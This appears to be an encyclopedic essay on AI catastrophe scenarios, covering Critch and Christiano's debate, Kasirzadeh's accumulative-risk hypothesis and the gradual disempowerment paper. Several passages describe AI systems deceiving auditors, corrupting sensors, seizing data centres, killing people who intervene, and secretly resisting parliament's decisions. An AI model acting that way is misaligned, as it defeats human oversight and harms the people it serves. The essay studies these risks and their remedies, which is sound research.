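Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to keep the check-ins. If both keep them, each board values the result at 3, and if both drop them, at 1. If only one drops them, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each board does better by dropping the check-ins whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps them and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops them. An honest AI adviser could explain this, but the board would still have a reason to drop them unless both companies could commit to an agreement. Critch is therefore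 right that aligning each system with its owner doesn't automatically solve the coordination problem between owners, and Christiano accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

But Christiano's side also argued that governments could respond to warnings by reaching an agreement. Carl Shulman, who had also commented on Christiano's 2019 story, pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced more than $54 trillion of the world's annual output of over $130 trillion. Those governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them that everyone was going to die, including the leaders themselves, they would be few enough to negotiate an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war rather than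 to cutting carbon emissions.

Another commenter tried to defend the bargaining-failure scenario by imagining military AI systems that honestly but mistakenly advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand control to systems so bad at predicting disaster. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might see AI outperform them in many fields and wrongly assume it was competent in this one too.

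Shulman's argument is strongest when the outcome is extinction, which almost every government has a reason to prevent. It is weaker when people slowly lose influence but are left rich and comfortable. A government told honestly that its citizens will matter less to the economy in thirty years might accept that outcome, particularly if a neighbouring country seems likely to profit from refusing to hold back. Critch's story ends in extinction, so the exchange left this milder outcome largely unexamined.

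### Christiano's version of the same world

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which tells a similar story as a failure of alignment. "Outer" refers to the target that developers train a system towards. The systems in this story faithfully learn the wrong target, which is to make things look good to people who judge the results afterwards.

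Machine learning takes over factories, finance and weapons design, until people can no longer assess the systems' plans and can only look at results. Early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake earnings. In a war game, automated drones let the enemy take a city as long as reassuring messages keep coming from it. People respond with more cameras, more audits and penalties for deception discovered later. These measures work for a while, and the systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually discover.

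Watchdog systems could warn people, but developers train some of them to reassure and others to raise alarms, so people can't tell real dangers from invented ones. Competition also discourages countries from stopping their automated economies, since a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually machines corrupt the sensors, seize data centres and replace the records with ones that always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

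Christiano insisted that the individual machines were at fault. None of them was trying to help people but failing because of how the machines interacted. The Ponzi adviser could predict that its client would object, and it went ahead anyway. An aligned watchdog would have explained the risk as well as it could, including how the sensors might fail.

Much the same economic process can end with or without machines seizing control. Christiano's slow loss ends in a takeover in the strict sense, because machines seize the means of finding out what is happening and use force. In Critch's first version, nobody seizes anything, and people discover that they can no longer stop companies that have been running for years. His fastest version comes closer to a takeover, since lethal drones visit national leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons.

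### Alignment, competition and where to work

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about terminology. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that if you multiply a number by itself a million times, 1 stays 1 but 0.9999 becomes practically zero, so an almost perfectly aligned system may still lead to a terrible outcome. The comparison assumes that small errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, but he didn't think Critch's systems were anywhere near the borderline.

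One commenter suggested that the real issue was how much effort the check-ins would take. If a small team could complete one in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and boards would be abandoning a workable safeguard under competitive pressure. If a check-in took a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, the safeguard would never have been practical. The commenter took Christiano's story as an example of the second case, in which a society tries constant vigilance, which eventually fails.

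They also disagreed about the strength of competition. Critch argued that entities which only want more resources tend to beat those that also care about, say, parents having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny. He imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99% and one person saves only 95%, and estimated that this person's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple model suggests an even smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the share left is

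10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

a fall of about 31%, and the person is still nearly 6,900 times richer than before. On this view, people could afford to keep themselves alive and well without losing the race.

Critch replied that he was more worried about the early years. In his example, two societies both want to preserve human values, but a more ruthless business culture develops inside one of them, too subtly to alarm anyone. It makes that society more productive, so the other copies it. He added that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with one another more easily than the societies could. Christiano asked for an example. He said an American manufacturer would do worse if it gave its methods to Chinese rivals, while selling the methods would be exactly what American owners wanted. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other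 less when both would gain. But companies that work for their shareholders could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why companies indifferent to people would win.

Critch and Christiano still disagreed about where an additional researcher would do the most good. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want products that follow instructions, so he favoured research on bargaining and cooperation among AI systems and their owners. Christiano noted that in Critch's story the companies try to control their systems and fail. Kosoy and Shulman added that aligned AI could do much of the later research on cooperation.

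Rohin Shah offered a way to reconcile them. He thought both stories required a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. On this view, better coordination would have prevented the disaster just as alignment would have, which weakens the case for blaming misalignment alone. It weakens Critch's separation equally, because a disaster that requires misaligned systems isn't evidence of what happens when every system is aligned.

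### Obedient AI and Critch's forecast

By 2024 Critch had changed the story, and the new version answers part of Christiano's objection. In the healthtech post he attributed the danger to "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expected 1% to 10% of people to tolerate this, some out of misanthropy and others because they care more about short-term goals. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already felt this way. AI systems could do exactly what these developers told them to and still help build an economy without people.

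If misalignment is defined only in relation to a system's developers or users, these systems are aligned. The new version shifts the blame to a minority whose power grows as they automate, which brings it closer to power concentration, although Critch expected that minority to die too. One reader commented under the post that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The reader thought it would be harder to get agreement that extinction was coming and agreement on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both.

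Critch, who had founded a healthcare company, proposed to remedy this by building up industries that serve people, especially healthcare, so that those industries would have the money and influence to lobby for human interests. Another reader asked how people could keep that influence without any economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that the purpose of his proposal was to keep some such power.

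In October 2024 he put the chance that humanity would survive the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that people would survive that stage but gradually cede control and then die out. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His figures imply that if people survive the first stage, they still have about a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying out through gradual loss of control.

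These probabilities are one person's judgements, and they had risen steeply. In the 2021 exchange he gave at least a 10% chance this century to a race between cultures that ends in extinction, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. The 2021 estimates and the later forecast don't cover quite the same events, so the increase is hard to measure.

When a reader asked whether the two risks overlapped, Critch said his 35% included any case where an early loss of control leads to an economy without people. The process he feared could therefore occur in anywhere from 50% to 85% of futures. As with the 2020 survey, the figures don't show how often one risk leads to the other.

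Christiano has since become more worried about a sudden disaster. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it.

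## Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative pathways

Christiano described a slow loss of control followed by a sudden breakdown, both caused by misaligned AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a similar progression with a different cause. In her account, many AI systems do ordinary kinds of harm, such as spreading disinformation, displacing workers and helping hackers, until society is so fragile that a single shock makes it collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), she contrasts this path with the better-known one in which a superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) destroys or disempowers humanity.

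Kasirzadeh defines both as hypotheses about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger from superintelligence is "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to one of these outcomes. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller, less severe disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

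Kasirzadeh aimed partly to settle a dispute between researchers who study the social harms of AI and those who study existential risk. The two groups often treat their subjects as unrelated. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of the harms Gebru studies could together become existential.

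### Ord's decisive moment

Kasirzadeh takes the decisive view from Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. He writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

But a decisive moment need not be abrupt. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes several passages in which Ord allows for slow disasters. For climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. He would also count a decision to give up technological progress for ever, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers straight away, but the child's future may already be lost. Ord's view therefore requires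 a moment when the future is lost, though people might not notice it. Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis adds suddenness and a superintelligence, so her criticism applies better to the usual stories about AI than to Ord's definition.

Some definitions do without a single moment. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers one that measures how much of the future's expected value disappears between two dates. In simplified notation, an existential catastrophe occurs between times 1 and 2 if

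E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − Eₓ),

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected value of the future at each time, Eₓ is its value if humanity died out at once, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose unrecoverable collapse is as bad as extinction, with a value of 0, and every other future has a value of 1. If twenty years of erosion raise the chance of collapse from 2% to 60%, expected value falls from 0.98 to 0.40, a loss of about 59%. With α at 50%, the erosion is already an existential catastrophe, even if the triggering event never comes, whereas with α at 90%, only the collapse would be one. The choice of α therefore partly determines how much of the accumulative path counts as catastrophe and how much as preparation.

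### One superintelligence or many ordinary systems

Kasirzadeh compares the two paths using systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to the rest. Her main example of the decisive path is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people because they could switch it off, or because it could turn their bodies into paperclips.

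The disturbance comes from a single superintelligence on the decisive path and from many separate AI systems on the accumulative one. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of society because factories, power grids and communications are connected. Ordinary AI systems affect particular sectors, and the damage spreads only where those sectors depend on one another. A faulty trading program, for instance, harms financial markets first and other businesses later.

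On the decisive path, the paperclip maximiser acquires computing power, becomes more capable and uses its new abilities to acquire more. Nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. On the accumulative path, each disruption makes the next one harder to correct. A government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, then respond to citizens' resistance with still more, weakening democratic institutions each time. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag, with partial recoveries.

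Christiano's sudden breakdown fits neither of Kasirzadeh's two pathways. Like the accumulative pathway, it begins with many AI systems and spreads through failures in connected sectors, but some of those systems seek power and end up with it. Kasirzadeh allows that there may be other pathways.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

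In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Even private messages that seem to come from trusted people may be fake. Hackers have taken over household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves, and AI systems single some of them out for unfair scrutiny. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

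An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots break out, and people who have spent years reading disinformation are hard to calm. AI systems in healthcare and communications start making serious errors because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

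The same attack might be survivable in a healthier society, because most steps from blackout to war depend on earlier damage. If people trusted official announcements, more of them would follow instructions about rationing and repairs. Stock exchanges in a sounder economy could close for a week and reopen. Countries on good terms could send each other engineers and spare transformers. The blackout would still kill people, but it would be less likely to start a war.

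The scenario has weaknesses as evidence for the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that even a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the scenario uses a massive one, an attack on the grids of three continents. Some of the five harms also contribute little. The engineered pathogens play no part in the collapse, and the rights infringements don't lead to any particular step in it. A better test would be to imagine the same attack several times, removing a different harm each time, and see whether society still collapses. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of how the harms interact, which could allow that kind of comparison.

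### Recovery, prediction and resistance

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is also an awkward example because most of the disruption passed.

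The largest gap in Kasirzadeh's argument is whether the collapse would be irreversible. Her MISTER scenario ends in widespread war and disorder, but nothing in it would clearly stop the survivors from rebuilding. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it is easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could cause a permanent existential outcome. They count a collapse as irreversible only if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that such a collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

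She also answers the complaint that so many interacting harms are impossible to track or predict. She considers this complexity an advantage because it makes the hypothesis more realistic than the paperclip story and leads researchers to look for thresholds and early warning signs. But she leaves open how to set the thresholds and which signs would show that a society can no longer correct itself. Until someone answers these questions, regulators can use the hypothesis to justify monitoring society, but not to decide when to act.

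A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. People have often resisted new technology, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 or writers' unions bargained over AI in 2023. Kasirzadeh's zigzag leaves some room for recovery, but the protests in MISTER only add to the disorder. The critique describes a possible conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people whose jobs it has taken. This conflict might force governments to slow down, or it might be the shock that a fragile society can't withstand.

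### Risks that fall between frameworks

Kasirzadeh argues that institutions are badly placed to notice accumulating harm because they use some frameworks for social and ethical AI risks and others for catastrophic, extreme or existential ones. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". In the MISTER scenario, a privacy regulator, a bank supervisor and a cybersecurity agency might each see a manageable problem in its own field while nobody examined how the three problems affected one another.

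For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms combine as to how a superintelligence might fail.

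Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk. It would justify nearly the same monitoring even if the collapse were temporary. The case for giving accumulating harms as much attention as decisive risks is easier to challenge, because it depends on how likely a permanent collapse is.

### Why weak AI might still be dangerous

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used the distinction to criticise the account of survival in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025). The paper begins with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these two claims, which leaves four kinds of survival story. AI might reach a technical plateau, where scientific obstacles stop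 it from becoming extremely powerful, or a cultural plateau, where people ban further development. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Vredenburgh argued that a technical plateau wouldn't end accumulative risk, because weaker AI in every bank, army and ministry could still make society fragile. She compared this to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Few banks failed, so regulators had little reason for alarm until the whole system was vulnerable.

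The comparison also gives reason to doubt that an AI accident will frighten governments into a ban in time. If society absorbs every small shock until it is close to collapse, the first accident large enough to persuade governments may also be too large for society to survive. Vredenburgh therefore recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to see whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. For the country in the opening example, this might mean switching off the benefits system for a week to see whether officials can still pay pensions.

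She was also sceptical that the precautionary principle, the rule that one should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, would lead governments to act. Suppose a government approves 1,000 uses of AI one at a time, and each adds an independent 0.02% chance of catastrophe. Each approval looks harmless, but the combined chance is

1 − 0.9998^1,000 ≈ 18%.

The principle doesn't specify whether to assess each approval separately or all of them together. This difficulty applies to both pathways, since Vredenburgh notes that decisive risk can also build up this way when a company releases a long series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last.

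Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that their model covers very long periods. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the model consistent but makes the plateau less reassuring, because nobody could tell whether AI had stopped at a safe level without knowing what it would do to society over centuries.

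Replying to another critic, they doubted that unrest over automation would produce a lasting ban. In most cases they knew of, unrest had only delayed the technology. One exception is New Jersey, where a law that such worries helped inspire still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They added that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely.

### A takeover attempt as the trigger

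Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative path as an alternative to the decisive one, but the accumulative path also has two stages, erosion and then an event that brings about the collapse. Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to separate the two paths. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the steady growth of nuclear arsenals, while Vredenburgh gives nuclear war as an example of decisive risk. Both comparisons are reasonable, because countries build these arsenals over decades but can launch the weapons in minutes.

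Kasirzadeh's definition doesn't rule out an attempted takeover as the triggering event, and in MISTER she never identifies who planned the attack on the power grids. It could have been a power-seeking AI system that could defeat a society only if that society was already divided and its infrastructure was failing. On her accumulative path, no single AI application is an immediate existential threat, and this system wouldn't be one without the earlier erosion. But her three contrasts place the single dangerous system on the decisive path and the many ordinary ones on the accumulative path, which leaves no obvious place for a combination of the two, and she doesn't discuss one.

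A failed takeover that destroyed the power grids could cause the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but a successful one might keep the grids running under AI control, which would be a different catastrophe. Proponents of the staged account can therefore use her hypothesis to argue that erosion makes *collapse* more likely. To extend it to takeover, they would also need to argue that the same weaknesses help an AI system seize and keep control.

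Cappelen and colleagues came closer to describing the combined case in their reply to Vredenburgh. They argued that how quickly a catastrophe develops is independent of how it ends, and gave the example of AI systems that slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. In this example AI systems gain power over time, whereas in MISTER damage to society builds up. Both can happen together, as when a ministry gives procurement to an AI system and loses the staff who understood the work. But restoring public trust would do little to limit the system's power, and the disinformation would largely remain even if that power were limited.

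Grey and Segerie use Kasirzadeh's terms with different meanings. They place both decisive and accumulative failures under systemic risk rather than misalignment, and treat the pair as equivalent to Christiano's "bang" and "whimper". Their example of a decisive failure is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They say that vulnerability builds up before decisive failures too. Kasirzadeh, however, calls a build-up of weakness followed by a trigger the accumulative path. Her main example of the decisive path, a misaligned superintelligence, would come under misalignment in Grey and Segerie's scheme. In this literature, "decisive" can therefore refer to a hostile superintelligence or merely to a sudden failure.

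### Collapse and continuity

The collapse Kasirzadeh describes also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which society keeps running. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mixes the two. It takes its definition of gradual loss of control from Kasirzadeh but its flowchart from a gradual disempowerment scenario, so only the definition includes a critical event.

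The difference affects which precautions would help. Backup power, larger bank reserves and emergency drills would make MISTER less likely. They might not help people in a country whose automated government works well but no longer responds to them, and could make that government harder to interrupt. A regulator watching for signs of collapse would find nothing wrong in such a country if the power stayed on, the banks stayed solvent and the hospitals kept treating patients.

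## The gradual disempowerment paper: the case for a separate risk

The main source for the separate-risk account is a paper Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They presented a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at a machine-learning conference that summer. One of the six authors, David Krueger, had argued two years earlier that most existential risk from AI is structural.

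### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
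3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If enough of them drift at once, people may become unable to command resources or affect events, and eventually unable even to keep themselves alive.

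Kulveit and colleagues use "aligned" more broadly than usual, applying it to economies, cultures and states. They call an economy misaligned if it stops producing what people want. An economy could therefore be misaligned even if it consisted entirely of AI systems that did exactly what their developers intended. Under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, such an economy would contain no misalignment.

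"Gradual Disempowerment" may start from too generous a view of existing institutions, although it denies in a footnote that they are ideal or just. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. This suggests that voting is a weak safeguard, but it could also be a reason to worry more about automation. If ordinary Americans had so little direct influence over policy and most still lived fairly well, something besides voting must have made institutions serve them.

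### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence "explicit alignment" and influence that comes from dependence "implicit alignment." For example, a tax office that needs clerks has to pay them and put up with those who work slowly, leak documents or refuse an order. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and they think people underestimate it because no society has ever existed without it.

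In the economy, implicit alignment works through wages. A bakery has to pay its workers, who spend the money on rent, clothes and food, so companies mostly earn money by making things that people want. If AI systems do the baking, the accounts and the deliveries, the workers lose their wages and with them their influence over what companies make. Earlier machines also put people out of work, but most of those people could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect fewer such jobs this time, because AI could compete with people in nearly all work that requires thinking. The bakery's owner still has money to spend, however, and Davidson's reductive account starts from that owner.

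Culture has depended on people in a different way, because a belief or an ideology has needed human minds to survive. This limits how much damage it can do to the people who hold it. For example, a sect that persuades all its members to starve themselves dies out. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to one another's work, so this limit could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, and ideas could spread among AI systems even if they only harmed people.

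Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government would resemble that of a rentier state, which gets most of its income from selling a natural resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens. Rentier governments need their citizens' work and cooperation less than governments that rely on taxing them, so the citizens have less to bargain with and tend to get less representation.

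The comparison supports a tendency rather than a rule. Norway is rich in oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Most countries that automate first will also have such institutions. But even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and its army, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated ministries and weapons wouldn't depend on people who could refuse, so AI could have a stronger effect than oil.

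### Richer, with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of wealth and influence, but their standard of living stays the same or improves. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, all of which go to people. Decades later it produces 2,000, but people receive only 6% of that, or 120 units. They are 20% richer than before and have lost nearly all their economic weight. In general, if output grows by a factor *g* and people's share falls from 1 to *s*, their income changes by a factor

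*g* × *s* = 20 × 0.06 = 1.2.

One of the most common objections to the paper, listed in co-author Raymond Douglas's follow-up post *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025), is that *g* will grow faster than *s* shrinks. This may well be right for bread and telephones, but a larger *g* doesn't help with anything in fixed supply. If everyone in the economy spends the same proportion of income on land, people who receive 6% of the income can afford 6% of the land. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute, as AI-run companies outbid people for things they need to live.

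### Moving the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if workers lose their wages, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the burden to the state without removing it. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue. Citizens could then exert influence only through politics, just as politicians were losing a practical reason to listen to them.

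The same thing can happen in the other direction. The lay summary of *Position* considers using political power and cultural attitudes to protect people's place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of that profit to influence policy and public opinion, and if they succeed, they will have more to spend next time.

People can depend on the state and still have political power. Pensioners rely on it for much of their income, yet they are among the voters politicians most fear to offend. But pensioners live in countries that still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, many of whom expect to become pensioners. The argument about shifted burdens therefore depends on several systems losing their need for people at roughly the same time. If the economy automates in ten years and the state in fifty, people have decades in which they can still repair the damage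 through politics.

### What separates it from takeover

On this account, gradual disempowerment can happen even if each AI system follows its instructions, without coordinated power-seeking or a sudden jump in what the systems can do. In the country from the opening example, the procurement system could buy at the lowest price, the permit system could apply the building code and the tax system could collect what the law requires. Every minister would be satisfied and inspectors would find no deception in any system, but the country could still end up with a government that no longer needed its citizens for anything.

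In Christiano's story of slow loss, AI systems optimise for something people didn't want. In "Gradual Disempowerment", people may get what they asked for from every individual system, yet lose influence because the systems make their participation unnecessary. Competition then keeps people from reversing the change, as it does in the production web. Douglas has complained, however, that many readers reduced the paper to a claim about competition. He points out that societies already contain patterns that tend to gain influence, some of them without any rival. A drug can take over a person's life although it offers no competitive advantage. A world government that ended competition between countries would still have to deal with internal flattery, vote-buying and coalition-building.

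The two risks are less separate than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment doesn't require *coordinated* power-seeking, but their argument is compatible with AI systems seeking power without coordinating. They describe methods of aligning individual systems as "not sufficient", which leaves open that such methods are necessary. And if AI pursues existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, a system with bad goals of its own would have many opportunities to pursue them in the same economy.

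The paper makes the case for a separate risk, but in their informal writing its authors don't all treat the three accounts as rivals. One of them told a reader that the paper had left the relationship with takeover undeveloped, and that they were interested in gradual disempowerment in large part because they thought it increases the risk of takeover, as races between developers do. That is the staged account. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, has suggested that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem, which is close to the reductive account.

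Part of the reason, according to Douglas, is that the process is easiest to describe with every other AI problem held fixed, but in reality it will happen alongside misalignment, coups and an arms race. Measures against one danger may make another worse. His example is a government that moves all advanced AI development into one national laboratory. This would probably reduce racing and so lower the risk from misaligned AI, but it could make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power relative to the state.

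### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem first. Governments could track how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many important decisions companies leave to it, and how large a part it plays in culture and lawmaking. Researchers would also need to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and find the thresholds beyond which the loss becomes critical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. It adds that even for military AI, where chains of command are unusually clear, researchers lack a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment.

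Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. He has also described plans to test how well AI can forecast the effects of policies, using language models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950. Douglas, a co-author, wants several indicators, partly because officials who aim at a single number may improve that number and nothing else. He also notes that the governments asked to act on the indicators may gain from citizens having less influence.

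Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It looked for conversations that might leave users with distorted beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common when people discussed relationships and how to live. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that seemed more likely to have these effects, which suggests that customer satisfaction is a poor warning signal.

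These effects on individuals can't show whether citizens are losing influence over a state. *Who's in Charge?* proposes a link between the two. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone, and their work reflects values that people working alone would not have expressed, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study doesn't test whether this is happening.

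A second group of remedies would limit AI's influence directly. Regulators could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict how autonomously AI systems act and prevent them from owning assets. Governments could tax the income AI generates and use the money to support human participation in important industries. Cultural norms could also discourage people from giving AI too much authority. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such limits have drawbacks. As AI becomes more useful, a company gains more by evading them and a country loses more by enforcing them alone. Douglas considers such red tape "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial" in the short term.

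Other measures would strengthen human influence instead of restricting AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and rules that keep law and science understandable to people. They also suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Douglas thinks that delegates able to bargain easily with one another would greatly weaken many, but not all, of the dynamics that worry him.

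The last group, system-wide alignment, is a research programme more than a policy. It aims to understand how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human values. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society. Douglas explains that giving individuals more power wouldn't solve the problem, because institutions shape what people want and people sometimes vote for things that harm them, so people and institutions have to influence each other.

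Most of these remedies would do little against a deceptive AI. Suppose the country's procurement system secretly intends to keep itself running whatever parliament decides. An index would show AI handling 80% of procurement whether or not the system was honest. Taxing the system's output or holding quicker elections wouldn't change its plans. Research on system-wide alignment wouldn't expose the system's intention unless it also produced ways to detect deception. Rules that keep its decisions understandable would help only if its explanations were true, and making it a delegate would give it more authority.

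Limits on AI autonomy and ownership would work against both gradual disempowerment and AI takeover. A system that owns nothing and cannot spend money without a human signature has fewer resources, whatever it intends, although it might still trick the person who signs. A perfect test for deception, by contrast, would not help citizens whose honest automated government no longer needed them. Judged by their remedies, the two risks are largely distinct, with an important overlap in restrictions on what AI systems may do.

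### From lost influence to catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways gradual disempowerment could end in existential catastrophe. In the first, the permanent loss of human influence would itself count as one, even if people lived comfortably. In the second, people would die out because they could no longer secure the substantial share of the world's resources needed to keep them alive and flourishing.

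The first depends heavily on the word "permanent". Sienicki and Sienicki, whose definition also requires that people can't recover their influence, note that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead that far. They score human influence from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only the present state, so a fall to 0.1 would be alarming without showing that the loss was irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect disempowerment to be permanent. In the past, people without much formal power often won more of it by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to fight. None of these would work in a country that needed no workers, taxpayers or soldiers. People would therefore have to resist while these methods still worked.

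In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this scenario, like Kasirzadeh's, includes only feedback that makes things worse. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will make people powerless could produce strikes, bans and new political parties well before it comes true. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The objection gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner.

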